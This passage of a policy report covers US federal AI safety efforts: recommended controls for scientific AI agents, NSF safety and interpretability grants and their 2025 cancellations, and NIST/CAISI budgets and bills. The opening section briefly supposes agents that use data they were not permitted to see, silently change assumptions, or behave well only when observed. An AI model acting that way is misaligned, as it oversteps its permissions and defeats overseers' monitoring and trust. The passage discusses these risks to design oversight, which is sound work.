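The most practical plans come from a working meeting on AI agents, whose recommendations appear in the Livermore slides. Participants proposed that scientists give an agent only as much independence as it needs, and increase it only after the agent has proved reliable. They matched the controls to what the agent does.

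| Use of the agent | Minimum controls |
|---|---|
| Searching literature and exploring data | Activity logs, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools |
| Analysis or simulation in many steps | Review of the plan, checkpoints and approval for costly steps |
| Repeated work with a validated method | Fixed software versions, tests after changes and signed outputs |
| Running instruments or other physical equipment | Predictable procedures, minimal permissions, independent monitoring and a kill switch |

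They also recommended judging how an agent reached its answer. An agent might calculate the right melting point for a metal using data it had no permission to see, or recover from a crash by changing an assumption without telling anyone. A test of the final answer alone would miss both. Scientists would keep a record of each serious run, including the agent's plans, its errors and every human correction, so that others could replay it.

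These proposals fill part of the gap that the FY2028 priorities memo left on the control of AI-run laboratories. The slides present them as recommendations for people building agents, not as binding rules. The proposals also base an agent's freedom on its record. That works for ordinary unreliability, but not for an agent that behaves well only while it is being observed, a possibility that DARPA asks AI Forge researchers to consider. The kill switch and independent monitoring are better protection against such an agent because neither depends on its good behaviour, but the working meeting proposed them only for the riskiest uses.

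The public will know least about AI in nuclear weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists systems "to ensure the safety and reliability of the U.S. nuclear stockpile" among the Genesis Mission's aims. "Safety" here means the safety of the weapons, which the AI is used to check. An error by the AI could be far more serious than one in an unclassified physics experiment, yet outsiders will have no way to review its tests. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that follows Livermore's weapons work, argues that the laboratory's part in Genesis deserves close public attention because of its classified data and computing power. Officials could address some of that concern without revealing secrets, for instance by publishing the controls they require before an AI system can influence a decision about the stockpile.

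### NIST joins the mission

In August 2026 NIST signed an agreement with the Department of Energy to take part in Genesis. CAISI would have been an obvious choice to help test scientific agents for hijacking and other faults, but NIST did not mention CAISI or model evaluation in its announcement.

NIST's contribution is two two-year projects with MITRE. In one, engineers will use AI agents and robots to raise drone production tenfold. In the other, they will develop agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, water plants, hospitals and other essential services, and repair the damage. NIST says it had earlier committed $20 million to the two centres that run these projects. It also plans to work with the department on biotechnology, quantum science and new materials.

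An agent that can quickly repair a power company's network needs extensive access to it, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could do great harm. NIST said it was discussing further areas of collaboration with the department, which could include independent testing of such agents.

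## National Science Foundation grants for safe and trustworthy AI

NSF opened a programme for university research on AI safety about eight months before the Commerce Department created AISI. Its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years for research on AI that learns from data and has to work safely in settings such as hospitals, courts and self-driving cars. NSF later paid for a shared platform for interpretability research and several university institutes that study trustworthy AI. In 2025 it cancelled more than 1,700 grants across all subjects and made far fewer new ones.

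### What the 2023 call meant by safety

NSF listed several "notions of safety" in the call: robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare but severe events, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings, and reliability when people make mistakes. The failures it wanted to prevent included crashes and wrong predictions, as well as less obvious ones such as unwarranted confidence and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last of these is close to the problem of wrongly learned goals that DARPA gave AI Forge researchers three years later.

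Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, name the conditions under which it would hold, and test the claim rigorously. NSF refused proposals in which safety was just a side effect of better accuracy. It also ruled out research on defending AI against attackers, including work on jailbreaks and trojans, probably because it funds security through other programmes. Jailbreaks and trojans are both central to what CAISI and IARPA mean by safe AI.

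NSF ran the programme with two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy makes grants on the risks of advanced AI and other subjects, and Good Ventures funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme, which probably covers both partners' contributions. That would leave NSF to provide $15 million. NSF chose the winners, though the partners could observe the review and read the reviewers' comments. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal.

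| Round | Planned | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 9 projects, $10 million | 11 projects, $10.9 million |
| 2024 | About 9 projects, $10 million | Total unclear |

Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years but had to include experiments on a real system. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) confirms that NSF selected researchers in the 2024 round but does not give their number or the amount awarded.

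### Two of the funded projects

Most of the 11 projects that NSF announced in 2023 concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other machines that act in the physical world. Only two are clearly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois. The balance reflects who applied and won. According to Alur and colleagues, most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, formal verification and similar fields.

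A University of Pennsylvania project combines reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with conformal prediction, a statistical way to put a limit on a model's errors. Suppose a robot uses a camera to estimate its distance from the nearest person. Engineers try it in 99 scenes where they know the true distance and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% guarantee, they take the error in position

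(99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.

If the 95th error is 0.4 metres, the error in a new scene has at least a 95% chance of being 0.4 metres or less, so the robot keeps an extra 0.4 metres away from people. Engineers do not need to know how the neural network works.

The guarantee holds only if the new scene is drawn from the same mix as the 99 test scenes. Fog would break that assumption, and the robot's own learning can too, because a robot that changes its behaviour goes to different places and sees different things. A 5% failure rate is also much too high for a robot that makes several decisions a second, and a guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 test scenes. It is hard to make such guarantees hold for a system that keeps learning, and the problem suits university research because progress may take years.

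The University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina are working on "Data-enabled Simplex". In an ordinary Simplex design, a capable but unproven controller drives the machine while a monitor watches. If the machine is about to leave the range of conditions known to be safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust takes over. For a car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a and a delay t before they act, the monitor has to intervene at a distance of

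v²/(2a) + vt.

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, needs 12 metres to stop. On a wet road that halves the braking, it needs 22 metres. A monitor that still assumes a dry road would act 10 metres too late, even if its software is correct. The researchers want a system that can learn about such changes and adapt. They then have to show that the learning does not introduce new errors into the monitor that everybody relies on.

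NSF's announcement covers only what the teams planned to do. The GRASP Laboratory at Penn likewise described only the plans for another project, in which its researchers Nikolai Matni and George Pappas proposed a feedback loop between a system's design and its behaviour in use. The funded researchers met at the 2025 workshop to discuss their results, but the workshop's report sets out a future agenda and gives no findings by project. Nobody appears to have published an overall account of what the programme achieved, which makes it difficult to argue for or against another programme.

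### The workshop of February 2025

The workshop took place at Penn five weeks after Trump returned to office. Alur and colleagues argue that companies give safety a low priority because it is hard to profit from, and that safety research is therefore a good use of public funds. They stood to receive those funds, but OSTP adopted much the same test for public funding two months later, when it asked the public how to rewrite the National Plan.

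Participants acknowledged the limits of existing methods. Researchers usually test image classifiers against small, mathematically convenient changes to the pixels, whereas rain and fog affect the images from real cameras. Formal verification gives guarantees but does not scale well to large models, and it is hard to apply to properties that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a picture contains a pedestrian. Monitoring a system in use is easier, but the correct answer is often unavailable to check the system's output against.

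The four working groups used a wider definition of safety than the 2023 call did. One covered attacks and defences, which the call had excluded. Another concluded that a model should count as unsafe if it gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons. Testing a large language model against this standard would require much better interpretability methods than anyone has.

Alur and colleagues refer to the programme's "first two iterations", which suggests they hoped for a third. But the 2023 call covered only FY2023 and FY2024, NSF has since archived the programme's page, and no third round seems to have followed. Some of the money is still in use. GrantEngine, a commercial site that copies award records, lists a project on small self-driving cars that runs until July 2027. Projects could last at most four years, so the programme's funding will probably run out by the end of 2028.

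### A platform for looking inside large models

In 2024 NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a platform for studying what happens inside a large language model as it answers. A commercial chatbot returns only text, but interpretability researchers also need to read and change the numbers that pass between the model's layers.

For example, a researcher might ask a model for the capital of France, then for the capital of Japan, and copy some of the model's internal numbers from the first question into the second. If the answer changes from Tokyo to Paris, the copied numbers probably encode which country is meant. DARPA asks AI Forge teams to provide this kind of causal evidence.

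The obstacle for most universities is the size of the models. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so it needs at least three processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps models running on DeltaAI, an NSF-funded computing cluster in Illinois, and researchers send NDIF their experiments. By March 2026, NDIF was offering free remote access.

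The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) can only offer models whose weights are public. The most advanced American models are closed, so a researcher who finds a way to detect deception in an open model may be unable to check whether it works on the models that most people use. Even so, NDIF is the clearest example of an NSF investment designed for interpretability from the start. An NSF official justified it partly by citing Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but the project continued after Trump revoked the order.

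NSF announced $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric and has committed the money in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, a copy of the federal award record stored in October 2025, lists total obligations of $6.19 million, or 69% of the announced sum, up from $1.61 million at the start. Nothing suggests a cut, because NSF often funds long projects in instalments, but later instalments depend on later budgets.

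### Institutes that study trust

NSF's largest AI grants go to its National AI Research Institutes, each of which usually involves several universities and lasts about five years. There were seven in 2020 and 29 by 2025. In 2023 NSF and its partners put $140 million into seven new institutes and presented their work as research on "ethical and trustworthy AI systems".

The University of Maryland and George Washington University lead the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) with $20 million from NSF and NIST. In August 2026, TRAILS gave just over $515,000 to five new projects. In one, engineers will make vision-language models faster and more reliable for drones flying over cities, and test them in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles. The other four are about people and institutions, including a study of why people react differently to the same AI failure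 and another of how local governments in Maryland and Washington put general AI principles into practice.

In 2025, NIST removed "AI fairness" from the skills it asks of consortium members. TRAILS, which NIST co-funds, still describes some of this work in terms of fairness and accountability, so the change evidently did not stop all the fairness research NIST had helped fund.

On 29 July 2025, six days after the Action Plan, NSF, Capital One and Intel announced the next large round, $100 million for five institutes, including one at Brown University for research on AI assistants (Brown University, 2025). The Brown institute is called ARIA but is unrelated to NIST's testing programme of the same name. NSF wants it to develop assistants that are "safer, more effective" and better able to work with people. NSF's acting head, Brian Stone, presented the investment as a way to strengthen the workforce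 and American competitiveness. The emphasis had changed since 2023, but research on trustworthy assistants fitted both the earlier emphasis and the new one.

In 2025, NSF did not renew funding for AI2ES, an older institute led by the University of Oklahoma that had received about $20 million over five years. AI2ES studied AI for weather and coastal forecasting, including what makes forecasters trust an AI system's advice. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* quotes the institute's director, Amy McGovern, as saying that the decision "destroys AI2ES". NSF gave no specific reason, but said that several early institutes were reaching the end of their planned awards and that further awards were possible.

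NSF also funds security research that overlaps with AI safety. According to NSF, its programme for open-source software gave eight teams up to $1.5 million each to deal with threats such as supply-chain tampering. The total, up to $12 million, is slightly more than the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. AI developers should benefit because they depend heavily on open-source software, but the research is about software in general.

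### How the 2025 cancellations unfolded

Political scrutiny of NSF's grants began before Trump took office. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a report criticizing them. On 11 February 2025, he published a database of grants that he linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The same month, NSF reviewed its awards for words related to DEI, as The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) reports.

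In early 2025, NSF dismissed about 10% of its workforce. The Computing Research Association objected in *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing* that the losses included many staff in NSF's computing directorate, which runs most of the agency's AI grants.

Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office led by Elon Musk, arrived at NSF on 14 April. Four days later NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a statement of priorities. In it, NSF (2025) said that efforts to widen participation in science must be open to all Americans and not favour some groups over others. NSF also said it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation in ways that could infringe free speech. AI remained among the administration's priorities, and nothing in the statement was directed at AI safety research.

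Cancellations began at once. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) counted around 430 cancelled grants worth $328 million. DOGE claimed 402 cancelled grants and $233 million in savings, a figure that may be lower because it left out money universities had already spent. Several people at NSF told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE was behind the cancellations and that they had bypassed the usual review by programme officers. NSF declined to comment. It did not allow appeals, on the grounds that it was not accusing researchers of wrongdoing.

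Panchanathan resigned on 24 April, and NSF cancelled another 700 grants the next day. Around the start of May, NSF leaders told staff to pause all new awards "until further notice", according to a Nature report cited by Education Week (2025). On 2 May, the White House proposed cutting $4.7 billion from NSF's budget of about $9 billion, and NSF cancelled 344 more grants, according to Michigan Public (2025). Nearly 200 cancellations that month were part of a wider termination of grants to Harvard, according to *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), from the American Educational Research Association. By then, NSF's planned layoffs and the closure of its division for equity in science education were on hold.

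Legal challenges to NSF's cuts had mixed results. On 23 June a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in *Thakur v. Trump*, and NSF restored grants across the University of California, but the ruling did not help researchers elsewhere. In September another judge let more than $1 billion of NSF's cuts stand (The Guardian, 2025). A court also struck down NSF's plan to limit universities' overhead charges to 15% of direct costs. For a project with $500,000 in direct costs at a university that normally charges 55%, the limit would have reduced overhead from $275,000 to $75,000. NSF still writes the 15% limit into new awards, to take effect if the courts allow it.

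Counts of the cancellations vary because they measure different things.

| Date of count | Grants | Value | What the value appears to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | 1,752 | $1.4 billion | Full value of the awards |
| 29 August 2025 | 1,552, plus 417 possibly reinstated | About $860 million | Money not yet spent |
| June 2026 | Not given | $762 million | Money unspent when NSF first disrupted the grant |

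The May figures come from NSF's own list, summarised in *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*, a notice from COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled research grants, compiled the others. Physics Today reported Grant Witness's August count, and the project's *NSF grant data update* (2026) gives the latest value. The $1.4 billion figure is quoted most often, but the later figures better indicate how much research money universities lost.

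The disruption resumed on a smaller scale in 2026. In April NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not fully disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. NSF had cancelled two of the 18 grants in 2025 and restored them after the California ruling. Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, suspected retaliation against a university whose staff had won in court, but offered no direct evidence. Ross, who helped create Grant Witness, also noted that suspensions do not appear in public grant records, so there may be others.

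### AI grants among the cancelled awards

Reporters named several cancelled AI projects, nearly all involving misinformation, bias or education. Casey Fiesler lost a grant on AI literacy more than a year before it was due to end, and suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in its summary. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) reports that researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant for a tool to detect AI-generated videos and photos. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information.

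Whether these projects count as AI safety research depends on the definition. NIST's work under Biden's executive order included detecting deepfakes, and the Action Plan also treats deepfakes as a problem, at least in the courts. If AI safety means only making AI systems reliable and controllable, none of the named projects clearly qualifies, and none is a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award.

Some of those awards were still at risk. Harvard had one for its project on generative AI, and it is unclear whether that was among the nearly 200 Harvard grants that NSF cancelled. Under the 2023 call, reviewers also had to consider a project's benefits to society, such as the participation of women and underrepresented minorities. A researcher who addressed those criteria could have written a project summary full of words that officials searched for two years later.

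Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, an early snapshot of 1,043 cancelled grants, includes 85 from the computing directorate, worth $44.6 million. These made up 24% of the cancellations outside education, social science and the director's office. In *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*, Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025) later counted 849 cancellations outside those three areas, apparently including grants that courts restored. If computing's share stayed the same, it lost roughly 200 grants, at least for a time. Their keyword search found links to DEI in 57% of the cancelled computing grants, which would leave about 90 of the estimated 200 without such links.

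Those 90 would cover all of computer science, from chip design to databases, so probably few were about AI safety. The estimate could be well off, because the snapshot predates the Harvard cancellations and keywords classify research only crudely. But cancellations would look like the main threat to university research on AI safety only if the estimate were far too low.

### The fall in new grants

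NSF also made fewer new awards, which attracted less attention than the cancellations because nobody is notified about a grant that was never offered. In its summer research programme for undergraduates, NSF cancelled 15 active grants in April 2025. Researchers on social media counted only 52 awards in the programme that year, compared with around 200 in a normal year, according to AIP, a shortfall about ten times the number of cancelled grants.

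Across NSF, new grants fell from 11,000 to about 8,800 in FY2025, according to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software. Its figures need some caution because it also gives the wrong dates for the cancellations. *DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion* (Griffin, 2026), a colleague's post on the same site, reports only 613 new grants by April 2026, about halfway through the fiscal year. Doubling that number to estimate the full year would exaggerate the shortfall, since NSF makes many of its awards in summer and Congress had approved the year's budget only in January. Ross independently described new grants as having "slowed to a trickle".

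If the FY2025 figures are even roughly right, NSF made about 2,200 fewer new grants that year, which is more than the number it had cancelled and not restored by August. Congress had held research funding at the previous year's level, so it did not cause the drop. More likely causes are the pause on awards, the screening of proposals and the loss of staff. For FY2026 Congress gave NSF only about 3% less than in FY2024, but FY2025 showed that a nearly intact budget does not guarantee a normal number of grants.

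The lack of a third round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants probably harmed AI safety research more than any cancellation did. Another year at the same level would have provided about $10 million for about ten projects. NSF had not promised to continue the programme, and it might have ended under any president. But in 2026, young researchers seeking grants to study safe learning no longer had a dedicated programme to apply to.

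### Computing power and research money in 2026

NSF leads the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and models from federal agencies and companies. Safe and trustworthy AI was among the pilot's first research themes. An NSF workshop in May 2024 looked at what a permanent version would need. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) lists these needs as computing, data, software, models, testbeds and education.

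In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. NSF says the programme will expand access to computing and data for AI-enabled science through partnerships with states, universities, companies and philanthropies. A month earlier, NSF had awarded $83 million for data systems with the same general purpose.

| NSF investment | Amount | What it mainly pays for |
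|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–24 | $20 million planned | Research on AI safety |
| National Deep Inference Fabric, 2024 | $9 million | Computing and software for interpretability |
| Award to Ziyu Yao, 2026 | $674,100 | Research on interpretability |
| Data systems, 2026 | $83 million | Data for AI-driven science |
| Regional hubs, 2026 | $100 million | Computing for AI-driven science |

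Computing power can help safety research a great deal, since a team studying how often a model fails may need to run it millions of times. But the team has no priority at the hubs over a chemist using the same processors to search for a new catalyst, and computer time doesn't pay a doctoral student's salary. By contrast, NDIF's staff built its software around a particular kind of experiment, so the money supports interpretability even though much of it is spent on infrastructure.

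NSF's testbeds, which the Action Plan also called for, fall somewhere between the two. Realistic trials can expose failures that a benchmark would miss. A testbed for farm robots could show whether they stop when a person walks in front of them, but it could also be used only to measure how quickly they pick fruit. How much a testbed contributes to safety depends on what researchers choose to measure and whether they get funding to do it.

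NSF still makes individual grants for safety research. Ziyu Yao, who took part in the 2025 workshop, won $674,100 over five years to study the internal mechanisms of language models, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026). The award came through CAREER, NSF's general programme for early-career faculty, and averages about $135,000 a year, perhaps enough for one doctoral student and part of Yao's time. In July 2026, NSF also made the first awards under its CyberAICorps scholarships, which train students in AI and cybersecurity for public service but do not fund safety research as such.

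The only new call on interpretability or reliability that NSF clearly backed in 2026 was AI Forge, its joint programme with DARPA. Unlike Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, AI Forge is open to research on attacks and defences, but its projects last one year instead of up to four. A team that wanted to spend several years on guarantees for a robot that keeps learning would have been a natural applicant to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, but in 2026 it would have to divide the work into one-year projects or compete with the rest of the field for an ordinary computing grant.

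## What Congress was asked for and what it provided

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides for a June 2026 presentation, lists CAISI's entire FY2026 budget as $11.0 million and the President's request for FY2027 as $28.0 million. The FY2026 budget is about the same as what NSF awarded to 11 university projects on safe learning in 2023. The slides do not show what AISI received in earlier years.

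| Fiscal year | Request | Appropriation | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (AISI) | Not given | Not given | None |
| 2026 (CAISI) | Not given | Up to $10 million | None |
| 2027 (CAISI) | $28.0 million, or $27 million by another count | No full-year amount yet | $20 million in a bill that has not passed |
| 2028 to 2032 (CAISI) | None yet | None yet | $20 million a year in the same bill |

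### Why the figures for CAISI differ

In the explanatory statement for the FY2026 appropriations, Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's work on AI and allowed "up to $10,000,000" of it for expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less and still followed the instructions.

NIST's own figures are $1 million higher in both cases. The House Science Committee lists $56.0 million for AI at NIST in FY2026, and Gates and Szakal list $11.0 million for CAISI. The most likely explanation is that NIST added $1 million to CAISI from its general laboratory funds. The AI figure was a minimum, so NIST could exceed it. The $10 million limit applied to money for expanding NIST's AI work, so it may not have covered what CAISI already received from the laboratories. However, the slides do not explain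 the difference, and rounding could account for some of it.

Estimates of CAISI's share of the FY2027 request also differ. The President asked for $17.0 million more for AI at NIST. Gates and Szakal attributed all of it to CAISI, which would bring CAISI's budget to $28.0 million. The House Science Committee attributed $16.053 million to CAISI and $0.947 million to adjustments to the existing budget, which would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million.

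### What the increase would pay for

CAISI's share of NIST's laboratory funding would almost triple. In FY2026 it was

11.0 / 843.9 = 1.3%,

and under the request it would be

28.0 / 729.2 = 3.8%.

With the lower figure of $27 million, the new share is 3.7%. Most of the change comes from CAISI's larger budget, but part comes from cuts to the rest of the laboratory programme, which would fall by 16%, from $832.9 million to $701.2 million.

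According to the House Science Committee's breakdown, funding would fall by $28 million for quantum research and $19 million for biotechnology, a combined cut almost three times the increase for AI. The biotechnology cut could affect CAISI, which has to judge whether models could help someone make a biological weapon and may need advice from NIST's biologists.

About $11 million of the increase is for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their weaknesses and any threats to national security. Another $5 million is for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and for promoting AI that protects free speech and American values. The President sent Congress this request in April 2026. Two months later, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. If the pause continues, Congress would have good reason to ask how CAISI would use the $5 million.

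The request would also add 34 staff positions for AI at NIST. The $17.0 million works out to $500,000 per position, far more than a federal salary, so much of the money is presumably for computing, contractors and equipment.

### NIST's overall budget

Congress appears to have treated NIST generously in FY2026, but little of the extra money went to its laboratories.

| Millions of dollars | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee |
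|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

NIST's total funding rose by 60% in FY2026, but its laboratory funding fell by 1.6%. Nearly all the increase went to projects chosen by members of Congress, and many of those projects were outside NIST. The FY2027 request would cut the total by 54%, but by only 28% if those projects are left out of both years. More than half of the 28% cut comes from ending a programme that advises small manufacturers.

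Congress had already refused one large cut to NIST's budget. MeriTalk reported that for FY2026 the administration requested $325 million less for NIST than the agency had received the year before, partly on the grounds that NIST had funded awards promoting "a radical climate agenda". The Senate Appropriations Committee said the final bill rejected the administration's proposed cuts to NIST's research.

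The House Appropriations Committee was less protective this time, restoring the manufacturing programme but giving the laboratories slightly less than the President requested. The committee's Democrats calculated that this was $119 million below the FY2026 level. NIST's slides do not show how much of the House figure is for CAISI.

### FY2027 opened on a stopgap

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own set of five funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields that senators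 wanted to support at NIST and other science agencies.

Congress had meanwhile passed a stopgap funding bill. The House approved it on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began, and it funds agencies until 11 December (Marcia Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). A stopgap generally keeps funding at existing levels. It can include exceptions, and the White House has asked for some in the next one, including money for missile defence and fighting wildfires (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

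On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee introduced another stopgap, which would last until 19 March 2027 (Marcia Smith, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, 2026). It includes full-year funding for Congress itself, military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026), but NIST would still have to wait for its full-year funding.

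The delay matters even if CAISI eventually gets everything the President requested. At a rate of $11.0 million a year, CAISI would have received about $5.1 million by 19 March, 170 days into the fiscal year. If Congress then approved $28.0 million for the full year, CAISI would have to spend the remaining $22.9 million in 195 days, almost four times as fast as before. It could buy computing time that quickly, but it would struggle to recruit and vet 34 specialists.

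The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that even after a final law passes, the administration could delay or redirect research money unless the text includes stronger protections. CAISI is especially exposed if Congress again gives it "up to" a certain amount, because that wording sets no minimum.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

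On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032 ($120 million in total) and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A future president could still change the center's leaders and priorities but could not abolish it without Congress.

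Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported more funding but did not want a dispute over the amount to endanger the bill.

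As written, the bill would authorize less than the President requested for FY2027. Congress could still appropriate more, but members who wanted to hold down CAISI's budget could cite the lower figure.

An authorization of $100 million would not have provided any money either. If appropriators had taken the money from the House's $725.4 million for laboratories, the rest of NIST's laboratory programme would have had $625.4 million, a quarter less than in FY2026. Obernolte's amendment would therefore have required a larger laboratory budget or cuts to other White House priorities such as quantum measurement.

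The same day, the committee approved several other bills that would give NIST more work, including a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems, a pilot programme on documenting models, and research on tracing the origin of digital content. The last of these resembles work that NIST removed from its consortium agreement in 2025.

The full House does not appear to have voted on Obernolte's bill since then. He was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would establish CAISI in law and override many state AI laws. The override would last three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Combining the two measures made CAISI's future depend partly on whether Congress would override state laws, a much more controversial question.

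By August the focus had moved to the FRONTIER Act. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add requirements on containing AI models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described Trahan's revised version as one of three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. A new regulator could take over CAISI's work or compete with it for the same few specialists.

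### Federal AI research by agency

CAISI's budget is tiny compared with total federal spending on AI research. The table combines the National Science and Technology Council's figures for spending in its AI category and for AI-related spending in its other categories. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Millions of dollars | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
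|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| Energy Department, including NNSA | 468 | 646 | 531 |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| All others | 491 | 481 | 337 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, accounts for the largest share of the federal total for AI research. Over three-quarters of its FY2025 figure comes from the AI-related parts of other work, mainly the analysis of large datasets. A hospital study that uses machine learning to find patterns in patients' records can therefore count towards that total.

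The FY2026 request is a third lower than the FY2025 estimate, but actual spending may not have fallen that much. The Council notes that spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed requests because agencies fund more proposals in them than planned. It also attributes the lower figures partly to the administration's search for savings. Congress then rejected much of the proposed cut to NSF, so the final FY2026 total is probably well above $2.8 billion.

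NIST accounts for about 2% of the request. CAISI's $11.0 million would be 0.4%, or about $1 in every $257.

### How the definition changes the safety share

The Council gives no amounts for the six focus areas within its AI category, so any estimate of safety spending requires an assumption. The simplest is that agencies split the $1,834 million they requested for the category equally among the six areas, or about $306 million each.

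| What counts as safety research | Amount | Share of the $2,823 million |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI alone | $11 million | 0.4% |
| CAISI, with the security and resilience area | $317 million | 11% |
| Security and resilience, with all work on evaluation and standards | $611 million | 22% |
| The same, with AI work in cybersecurity, robotics and networked physical systems | $716 million | 25% |

The security and resilience area includes interpretability and control. The third and fourth rows exclude CAISI because it is already counted under evaluation. The fourth row adds $105 million from the Council's figures for AI-related work outside the AI category. All the rows exclude robustness because the Council groups it with research on making AI more capable.

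The share of federal AI research money that goes to safety is about 65 times as large under the broadest definition of safety research as under the narrowest. An official who wanted to show that the government takes AI safety seriously could put the share at a quarter, while a critic could put it below 1%.

The assumption that spending is equal across focus areas also matters. If agencies planned to spend only 5% of the AI category on security and resilience, the second row would fall from 11% to under 4%. The fourth row is also a generous estimate, since it counts all AI work in cybersecurity, including AI tools that protect ordinary computer networks. Under most reasonable definitions, the true share is probably between 1% and 15%. That range is a judgement, and the Council could narrow it considerably by publishing an amount for each focus area.

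### The case that CAISI has too little money

CAISI counted 17 tasks in the Action Plan. Divided evenly among them, $11.0 million a year comes to about $650,000 each, less than half of what AI Forge will pay for a single university project. Some of the tasks are small, such as holding meetings, but others involve testing every important new model for several kinds of weapons-related knowledge.

CAISI's workload also grows without new instructions, because companies release models more often, agents need longer tests than chatbots, and each new ability may need a new benchmark. CAISI has drafted guidance on uplift studies but would struggle to run many on its present budget.

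Members of both parties on the House Science Committee accept much of this argument, and the President's FY2027 request suggests that the White House does too. But they have not shown how much money CAISI needs. Neither $20 million nor $100 million comes from a published estimate of its workload, and CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations on a small budget. More money would also do little to make its results less secret or reduce turnover among its directors.

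### The case that industry should pay

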